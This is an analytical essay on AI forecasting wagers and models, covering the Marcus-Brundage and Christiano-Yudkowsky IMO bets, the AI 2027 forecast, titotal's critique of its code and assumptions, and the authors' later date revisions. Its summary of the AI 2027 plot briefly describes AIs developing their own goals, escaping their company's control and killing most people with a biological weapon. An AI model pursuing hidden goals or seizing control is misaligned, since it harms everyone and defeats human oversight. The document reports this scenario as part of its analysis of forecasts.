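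Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Even if it does everything else on the list, it must also produce a book, screenplay or discovery of prizewinning quality for him to win. One reader commented that hardly any people can do these things, so they far exceed what he would expect of AGI, and that Marcus probably had the better side of the bet. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but seven would be weak evidence that AI lacked it.

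The judges, whom both sides must approve, will also have far more discretion than Kapor and Kurzweil's. They can take months and consult anyone they like. They have to decide whether a task was feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody had tried it. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer. The proof task is more precise because its wording was clarified after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. An AI must now convert all 20 of 20 papers.

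There is no official count yet, since the judges will rule only after the deadline. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But Metaculus users also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert proofs. In September 2025, traders betting play money on a market listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that AI would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year.

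These estimates are old for such a fast-moving field, and AI may now appear to have completed more of the tasks. The reading tasks and the proofs seem the most likely. But as worded, most of the tasks require reliability, so an impressive demonstration isn't enough. For example, an AI that writes nine excellent obituaries but invents a fact in the tenth hasn't clearly succeeded.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Mathematical Olympiad

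Yudkowsky made a more limited wager with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought a sudden takeoff was much less likely than Yudkowsky did. They compared their probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem.

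They staked no money. Christiano proposed to score the result in bits, the base-2 logarithm of how much more probability one forecaster gave to what happened:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

By Bayes' rule, one bit of evidence doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's view is better. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would go from 50% to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky's view. A commenter objected that this was far too much, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead. Christiano moved the passage about doubling to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

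In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores at the International Math Olympiad. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that each company's system solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The contest's own graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Days earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had put the chance at 45%. According to a commenter on Mowshowitz's post, Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to "yes".

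He had already explained some of his error before the result, in a comment on the Manifold page. He wrote that he had first thought 2025 was totally out of reach, but had raised his estimate within a week after looking at actual problems. He called this "a classic case of overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He also attributed part of the error to public progress in mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

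The same comment shows how hard it is to word even a simple wager. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest and said he would have given the looser version about a 10% chance. The outcome turned out to be the same under either deadline. Christiano also had to specify time limits, partial credit and whether a company could adjust its system after seeing the problems.

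Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. A commenter who had said 30% would have beaten him by nearly another bit. Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the hardest problem. Neither system solved it (the sixth), which is why Mowshowitz considered the result less than clear-cut. However, Christiano was wrong about the most likely route to gold. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in an easy year, but the companies used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose.

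Christiano had also said in 2022 that if AI won a gold medal, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would shift less towards Yudkowsky's view if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Even a small shift may be more than the result justifies. Christiano admitted that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so fast progress there couldn't refute his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Both points fit poorly with a jump from 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder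 than any it had solved. If so, the medal was weak evidence of a sudden advance that summer. It still counted against Christiano's 8%, because the AI of 2025 was better at mathematics than he had expected in 2022.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better questions to bet on. Yudkowsky said he had offered several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on growth, and suggested a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, in which case the winnings would be useless to him.

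## The AI 2027 forecast and the critique of its model

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how an AI company could automate its own research in 2027, create superintelligence by the end of that year and lose control of it. The forecasters also published the computer model behind their dates and offered to pay people who found mistakes in it.

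### A forecast written as a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), and founded the AI Futures Project. The team cited its forecasting record as a reason to take the scenario seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, introduced one co-author, Eli Lifland, as the top-ranked forecaster in a programme run by the think tank RAND. Kokotajlo and colleagues also pointed to a scenario he had written earlier. They admitted that it got many things wrong, but said he had foreseen limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT.

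Lifland summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, AI makes AI software research 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027 China steals the leading American company's model, and soon AI can do all of the American company's programming. The AIs then improve themselves until, by December, they are far better than people at every mental task. Along the way they develop goals of their own, and an employee leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In the ending where the race continues, the AIs build a robot economy and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other ending, the company switches to a safer design and people stay in control. The team thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland said they wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming more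 certain of the outcome than they were.

He also said they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. It was still very unlikely to come true as written. If a story depends on ten independent events that each have an 80% chance, the chance of all ten is about 11%. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will also leave out surprises. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, that writer will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event over three years is about 67%. The fair test is therefore whether the story's overall path and timing hold up. It would be unfair to score it event by event, as Armstrong's volunteers did with Kurzweil's chapters.

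AI 2027 stated its uncertainty about the timing mostly in notes that readers had to click to open. In one on the first page, the authors called the task "impossible" and compared it to predicting the course of a third world war. In two later notes, they explained that they became less sure the further ahead they looked. In the story, AI takes over programming in March 2027, but Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, which can come well before the median when a forecaster gives a lot of probability to much later dates.

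### How to measure a time horizon

The forecast depends on measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mainly in programming, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then gives the tasks to an AI and fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A simplified version of that curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + *L*/*h*)

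where *L* is the length of the task and *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If *h* is one hour, the AI succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people. An AI with a 15-minute horizon might finish a 15-minute task in one minute, and it can keep working for longer than 15 minutes. METR's tasks have clearer instructions and tests than most work at a real company. The longest take people about 30 hours, so a time horizon of a year is an extrapolation far beyond them.

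METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since then. Lifland called the measure flawed but the most useful one available for extrapolating towards AGI.

### Two methods for one date

The team first forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They chose this milestone because they expected progress to speed up sharply once AI could do AI research.

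Their simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The forecaster chooses how long the horizon takes to double, how that doubling time will change, and what horizon a superhuman coder needs. The central estimate for the doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, a 45% chance that it would shrink, and a 10% chance that it would grow. In the shrinking case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The table shows how much difference the shrinking doubling time makes, counting 2,048 working hours as a year.

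| 80% time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 hours | 5 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours (about 1.5 months of work) | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 1 year of work | 13 | 58.5 | 33.6 |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73.5 | 36.9 |
| 128 years of work | 20 | 90 | 39.5 |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 |

The two versions hardly differ until the AI can do a day's work. After that they separate quickly, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. The terms are the lengths of successive doublings in units of 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, that finite sum meant the process died out, but here it means that growth is faster than exponential and, like a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date.

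A shrinking doubling time also makes the choice of threshold much less important. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Their forecasts would differ by 28 months if the doubling time were constant, but by less than eight months if it shrank.

The team then added time for making the AI cheap and fast, and adjusted for the help AI gives AI researchers. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range of dates. With Lifland's estimates, the median was August 2027.

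The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human scores on it, and then how much longer it would take before AI could handle tasks that take people about a month. They then added separate estimates for the remaining gaps between test problems and real work, such as handling much larger and messier programs. This method gave Lifland a median of December 2028.

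### titotal's objection to the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique whose title called the model "bad". titotal had first planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but examined the code in detail after millions of people had watched a video about the scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered briefly within days and at length months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

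titotal's main target was the shrinking doubling time. The team had given almost half of its probability to a curve that must reach infinity within a few years, on arguments that took up only a few paragraphs. One of those arguments pointed the wrong way. The team had noted that companies used to keep finished models to themselves for longer. OpenAI reportedly held GPT-4 for seven months after the main part of its training, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. But suppose the time horizon doubles five times between two models that come out 24 months apart, and the first had waited seven months for release and the second only one. The companies finished the models 30 months apart, so the true doubling time is 6 months instead of 4.8. Shorter delays before release make progress look faster than it is. The team accepted this and dropped the argument.

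A second argument was that horizons had recently doubled faster than before. titotal replied that the change could be temporary or a move to a new constant rate. The authors agreed that the speedup was weak evidence and said they relied more on two conceptual arguments.

The first of these concerns infinity. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, it has no length at which its success rate drops below 80%, and its time horizon is infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Lifland supported this with a thought experiment about a programmer who works 100 times faster than normal. If a person has only a 2% chance of solving a problem on any one try, someone with time for 100 independent tries, who can recognise success, will solve it with a probability of

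1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a person with an unimaginably large but finite number of years could accomplish a great deal. The AI Futures Project answered that people were using two different definitions. Some tasks may always be too difficult for any AI, but METR's measure compares AI only with what people can do. On that definition the authors have the better argument. It shows that growth must speed up eventually if AI comes to outperform people at everything, but it doesn't show that the speeding up starts at 15 minutes, or how strong it is. The authors had themselves written in April that it was unclear how much the argument proved about the period they were forecasting.

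Their other argument is meant to fill that gap. Lifland argued that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and correction of mistakes. Because those skills carry over between tasks, he expected each further doubling to be easier. titotal doubted that this applied to AI systems that learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for long ones.

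titotal also asked what could cause the fastest part of the curve. It takes AI from tasks worth 1,000 years of human work to tasks worth 10,000 in about five weeks. A company can't add much computing power, data or staff in that time, and the team counted help from AI separately. Lifland's reply would presumably be that an AI able to manage a thousand-year project has almost nothing left to learn about managing long projects. But companies improve AI by training new models, and five weeks is very short for that even if the new model needs few new skills.

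Lifland told AXRP that if his theory is right, success rates should begin to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, but that this did not seem to be happening yet. This is some evidence against the effect having already begun in 2025, though he expects the effect mainly for tasks that take weeks or months.

### An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds

titotal pointed out something odd about the formula. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction each time, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder within a few years. In his own assessment of the dispute, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that this exposed a fault in the model, though one that didn't affect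 a forecast starting at the real value.

The AI 2027 forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their theory, more capable AI makes doubling easier, so a less capable AI should take longer. By that rule, an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs about 36 extra doublings, each slower than the one after it, and its horizon reaches infinity about 160 years later. This is a good answer to the puzzle. It also ties the curve to the past, because the rule implies how long earlier doublings should have taken.

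METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-3, from mid-2020, at about two seconds. Leaving out any help from AI, the version with shrinking doubling times takes 5.7 years to get from there to 15 minutes, and the version with a constant 4.5 months per doubling takes 3.3 years. The actual interval was about 4.7 years. The first is about a year too long and the second about 1.4 years too short, so this check gives little reason to prefer either. The authors give less weight to results from before 2023 because METR used different and much shorter tasks for those models.

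A bigger weakness is that the original model treated the 10% reduction in each doubling time as exactly known. With a 7% reduction, task length would reach infinity after 64 months, and with 5% it would take 90. titotal called it "crazy" to give such an influential number no uncertainty, and Mowshowitz agreed that it should have had some. Lifland added a range in an update. He also tested his intuitions by judging how much harder some increases in task length were than others, then calculating the reduction those judgments implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. He didn't consider this strong evidence, and the spread between the two answers supports titotal's complaint that the curve rests on intuition.

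Even so, the AI 2027 forecasters moved further from titotal on this point. After more thought, they wrote that they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than the original 45%. They agreed that their published argument was underdeveloped, but revising it made them more confident in its conclusion. Someone who suspects them of defending their theory can fairly ask why better arguments appeared only after the criticism, though they did state those arguments in enough detail for others to attack.

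### The bug

By running the whole model backwards, titotal exposed a plain mistake. The model included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. It started at 1.1, meaning 10% faster than without AI, and in Lifland's version reached 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. In between, the code raised the multiplier by a constant percentage for each step of progress. Applied to 2022, the same rule gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down at the time. The rule implied that progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped it up by 3% to 30%.

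Lifland explained that he had meant to apply constant growth only to the part above 1. The multiplier would then start with 0.1 of extra speed and end with 7.5, and it could never fall below 1. If *f* is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder, the two formulas are:

published code: 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^*f*

intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^*f*

| Progress towards a superhuman coder | Published code | Intended |
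|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the distance before the start | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A quarter of the way | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Three quarters of the way | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Both formulas start and end at the same values, which may be why nobody on the team noticed the error. But halfway through, the published code made research three times as fast as it would be without AI, while Lifland had intended less than twice as fast. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later.

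It also made the model fit the past better. The team admitted that this was largely luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it, and Lifland took responsibility for a bug he thought they should have caught. The multiplier also affected what the team called the exponential case. Because AI sped up research in that case too, a horizon that doubled with every fixed amount of progress would double faster and faster in calendar time. titotal thought the label was misleading, and the team added a clarification to their write-up.

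Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the technical point about the multiplier but thought titotal was demanding too close a match with the past. An AI assistant may be nearly useless until it can work without supervision and then become valuable very quickly, so the future needn't look like the past. That is reasonable, but it means that past data can't test the most important part of the forecast.

### Many curves, few data points

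titotal's most general objection would remain even if the code had no bugs. METR's graph had eleven data points when the team built its model. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could barely tell them apart on the existing data. In one, the time horizon became infinite by 2030. In the other, it was a few months by then.

titotal next drew six curves, each with a plausible story about why it fits and which data points to ignore. In the most aggressive, doublings shrink by 20% each time and a superhuman coder arrives in 2026. METR's own steady trend reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. In the slowest, progress levels off like an S-curve and no superhuman coder ever arrives. titotal endorsed none of them. Modis's S-curves had the same difficulty with computing power, since very different futures can share the same past.

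The forecasters said they liked this part of the critique and that it would have fit on their own blog. They had mixed several curves for the same reason, and they agreed that their range of dates was still somewhat too narrow. But five of the six curves reach Jurkovic's threshold by 2031, so they don't show that every date is equally plausible. As titotal pointed out, this is because all the curves are based on the assumptions that current trends continue and that METR's measure tracks what matters.

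At first, new data did little to show which trend was right. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, about 0.8 doublings above the starting value. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-term trend. The authors also counted from the publication of their model and got about four months, which would match the faster recent trend. However, they counted 3.2 months between 1 April and 7 August instead of 4.2, and the correct doubling time is about 5.3 months. GPT-5 could therefore support a slow trend or a moderately fast one, depending on the starting date.

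titotal was harsher about the second method. The team had fitted an S-curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation never used the result. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The authors replied that the fit had informed those choices and that it was reasonable to adjust a trend by judgement. They conceded that the write-up hadn't made this clear and that RE-Bench served little purpose in the model, and they later removed it.

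### What the corrections changed

The team paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had reported other problems with the model without writing a long public critique. In their first reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that titotal's points weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. They later edited the comment to say that a significant change was plausible. When they had made all the corrections to the time-horizon method, the results with Lifland's estimates were:

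| | As published | After all corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for a superhuman coder | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| Chance of one by the end of 2027 | about 55% | about 30% |

titotal's bug accounts for about nine of those 27 months. The rest came from Johnson's points, less direct suggestions from titotal and some small changes of the team's own. Counting from publication, the corrections nearly doubled the median wait, from 28 months to 55.

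The forecasters revised their forecast, publishing a new date and probability. They also named the people who had found the problems and described the most important error in detail. But they rejected the word "bad" and called such corrections normal in a young field. As an example, they cited Tom Davidson's earlier model of AI progress, in which they thought fixing one mistaken estimate would move the median from about 2040 to about 2030. This example supports their claim that large errors are common, but it also suggests that any new model of this kind is likely to be wrong by several years.

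Lifland's overall forecast held up better than his model. His median was 2030, later than either method gave, because he thought the factors they left out would mostly cause delays. The corrected model gave a date within about a year of 2030.

An AI safety researcher who read the authors' long reply thought it more likely than not that AI needs at least one more fundamental breakthrough before it can work independently for very long periods. None of the corrections deals with this objection, and fitting a curve to METR's data cannot show whether the breakthrough is necessary. If there is a 50% chance that it is necessary, and it is unlikely to come by the end of 2027, the 30% falls to a little over 15%.

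### The graph and the missing warnings

titotal also accused the team of presenting guesswork as rigorous research. The clearest example was a graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed past models and a curve rising steeply towards 2027. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The curve hadn't come from the model at all. Alexander and Kokotajlo had nevertheless pointed to new OpenAI models that landed on it as early support for their forecast, although Kokotajlo warned that it was too soon to tell.

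The AI Futures Project apologised for the graph. Lifland had planned to replace it with a curve from the model but ran out of time before publication. While preparing the reply, the team also found that a coding error had made the curve rise faster in 2025 than they intended. They argued that the mistake had weakened their case, because the model's central path was lower than the curve. New results that fell on the curve were therefore higher than the model predicted, and better evidence for early dates. They were right that higher results favour earlier dates, but results above a model's prediction don't confirm the model, and readers who saw them fall on the curve would have thought the model was confirmed.

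The AI 2027 team denied that the write-up misrepresented the code, but conceded that the forecast had no explicit warning about how much it depended on judgement. Lifland had said in an earlier discussion that he hesitated to add one because some readers might then dismiss the work as useless, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. The forecast now carries a notice that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". In November 2025 the team added another notice to the website, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

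Lifland went further in a reply to another critic, who worried that people would stop taking AI safety seriously if 2028 came and nothing in the story had happened. He called the concern very reasonable and wrote that the team probably should have made its uncertainty about the dates clearer at release, or taken the time to move the story to a later year once Kokotajlo's median had changed to 2028. Rewriting it would have been a lot of work, and the team hadn't expected so many readers. He told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that the title led people to focus on the exact year more than the team had anticipated.

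The critic thought more warnings wouldn't have helped, because a detailed story with citations, statistics and many pages of research looks confident even with caveats in its notes. This seems right about most readers, because a date in a title is easier to remember than a probability in a note.

### Whether to act on a weak model

titotal wrote that a model needs strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. titotal had seen people make life decisions because of AI 2027, and declined to offer an alternative model, since it would probably be just as shaky. The advice was to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid any that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

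Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the question. A person deciding whether to go to law school gives up a lot now for a benefit spread over decades, and if they ignore AI in that decision, they are assuming that it won't matter soon. He thought explicit models, adjusted by judgement, were better than judgement alone, and compared them to the American military's war games for a conflict over Taiwan. He also said that extreme uncertainty could mean almost anything. A person who spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over the next thousand years gives it a 1% chance in the next ten, while someone who gives a little weight to the predictions of the heads of AI companies will reach a much higher number.

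Whether a flawed model helps with a decision depends on whether its errors are large enough to change the choice. Suppose a law degree pays back twice its cost if no superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, and nothing if one does. The degree is then worth starting only if the chance of a superhuman coder by then is below 50%. That chance was about 55% in the published model and about 30% in the corrected one, so a student who trusted the published model would have stayed away, even though enrolling was the better choice under the corrected one. But a government precaution that is worth taking at any chance above 5% would be justified under both versions, and even under a model with much larger errors.

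Some commenters disputed that a weak model is always better than none. One pointed to "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. European politicians cited it in support of spending cuts before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. People may accept numbers when they would have been more careful with an openly stated hunch. Another commenter argued that if a result depends heavily on a few numbers that forecasters choose because they feel right, the forecasters might as well draw the graph by hand.

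Lifland says his median forecast for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after he worked on the model and saw METR's trend. Some of that shift may have come from a calculation that contained the bug. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, in large part because of the same model. Their forecasts had been most of a decade apart, and the exercise brought them closer together. That is some evidence that they learned from it, although they could both have been following the same mistakes.

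The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that people who warn about AI should submit their work to peer-reviewed journals. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that titotal's critique was peer review, and that it had worked. The critic did find serious errors within about three months, because the team had published its code and offered money for corrections. But by then the scenario had reached a huge audience, most of whom will never read about the errors. The team replied, correctly, that the story had gone viral and the model had not, but they had offered the model as a reason to think 2027 was plausible.

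Lifland and titotal agreed more about what people should do than about what to call the model. Lifland agreed that plans should allow for extreme uncertainty, and said few people should do anything they would badly regret if AGI took decades. He asked that they also avoid plans that would fail if AGI came soon. titotal gave no probability of AGI coming soon, so readers can't tell how much weight titotal would put on preparing for it.

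## How the AI 2027 authors' dates have moved since

After correcting their model, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during the rest of 2025 and earlier again in 2026. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was only a few months later than it had been when AI 2027 came out.

### The dates and the milestones

The two men have forecast three milestones. AI 2027 used the superhuman coder, which outperforms an AI company's best programmers. In December 2025 they switched to the automated coder, which is somewhat easier to reach. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The third milestone is AGI, which requires an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When a reader asked, one of the forecasters said this included designing a robot that could win a university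 competition.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts since 2018 for when AGI will arrive. The last two rows of the table come from later updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
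| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | slightly earlier |

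Some of the early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040, and his November 2020 date is for a "point of no return". Lifland's 2060 is for "transformative AI". But the biggest changes clearly came before AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median fell by about forty years between 2018 and late 2020, and Lifland's by almost thirty between 2021 and the end of 2024. Lifland said in 2022 that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two tests, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge.

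Their medians for coding are earlier:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| January 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

Lifland forecast 2030 in both April 2025 and April 2026, but the second forecast was for an easier milestone, so he had come to expect slightly slower progress.

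### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published. Astral Codex Ten mentioned the change in its launch post, subtitled "Or maybe 2028". Kokotajlo said Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" argument had convinced him, but added that it probably did so because his intuitions had already shifted after companies began getting smaller gains from training bigger models. The team later removed the benchmark that the argument started from.

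In July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI to 2033. He cited the corrections to the model and a METR trial in which software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. In August Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In November he said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

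The team then replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later. A large part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would help with AI research before coding is fully automated. titotal had found the bug in the old model's estimate of this same quantity. Much of the shift to later dates therefore came from a better model rather than from disappointing new AI systems.

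Lifland expected an automated coder a year and a half later than the new model predicted, but AGI a year and a half earlier, because the model left out how AI would help design chips and affect the wider economy.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed direction and moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had revised its set of tasks and measured several new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The new results showed time horizons growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

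Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The lower threshold requires log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 fewer doublings, which is about six months at his new rate and could explain roughly a third of the change in his date. This part of the change is the least secure because it depends on his impression of a model rather than on a measurement. The faster trend probably mattered more, since Lifland's date moved at least as far and the update mentions no such change in his threshold.

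In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their new dates as only slightly earlier. The main change was in method. They doubted the time-horizon method because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they came to prefer, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI.

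In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is today's uplift and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the number of doublings still to come is

log₂(19 / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well:

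| Coding uplift today | Doublings left | Automated coder, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 (top of a range from METR) | 6.6 | spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 (survey of Anthropic's staff) | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The full model gives earlier dates because it lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more of the work. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, quoting Kokotajlo's forecast page, put that model's median at October 2027 with uplift. The same reader gave Kokotajlo's AGI median as November 2028.

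The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because the newer model was unusually good for its date. They argued that employees' tendency to overrate their own product doesn't matter unless it has been growing. But the 1.25 was a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey, so the two may not be comparable. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

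All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admitted they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland still set his own date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

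### The press and the complaint

Several newspapers reported the longer dates around the turn of the year. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Lifland and colleagues published their clarification in January 2026 to complain about these reports. They said that journalists had made three mistakes:

- implying that the team had been confident about 2027;
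- comparing the old most likely year with a new median;
- treating the dates shown on the team's website as Kokotajlo's, when they used Lifland's estimates.

The first complaint is too harsh on *The Guardian*. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which appears to be a reprint of the *Guardian* report, says that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. The complaint fits *Inc* much better. Its headline claimed that the expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the scenario people die in 2030, and in only one of the two endings.

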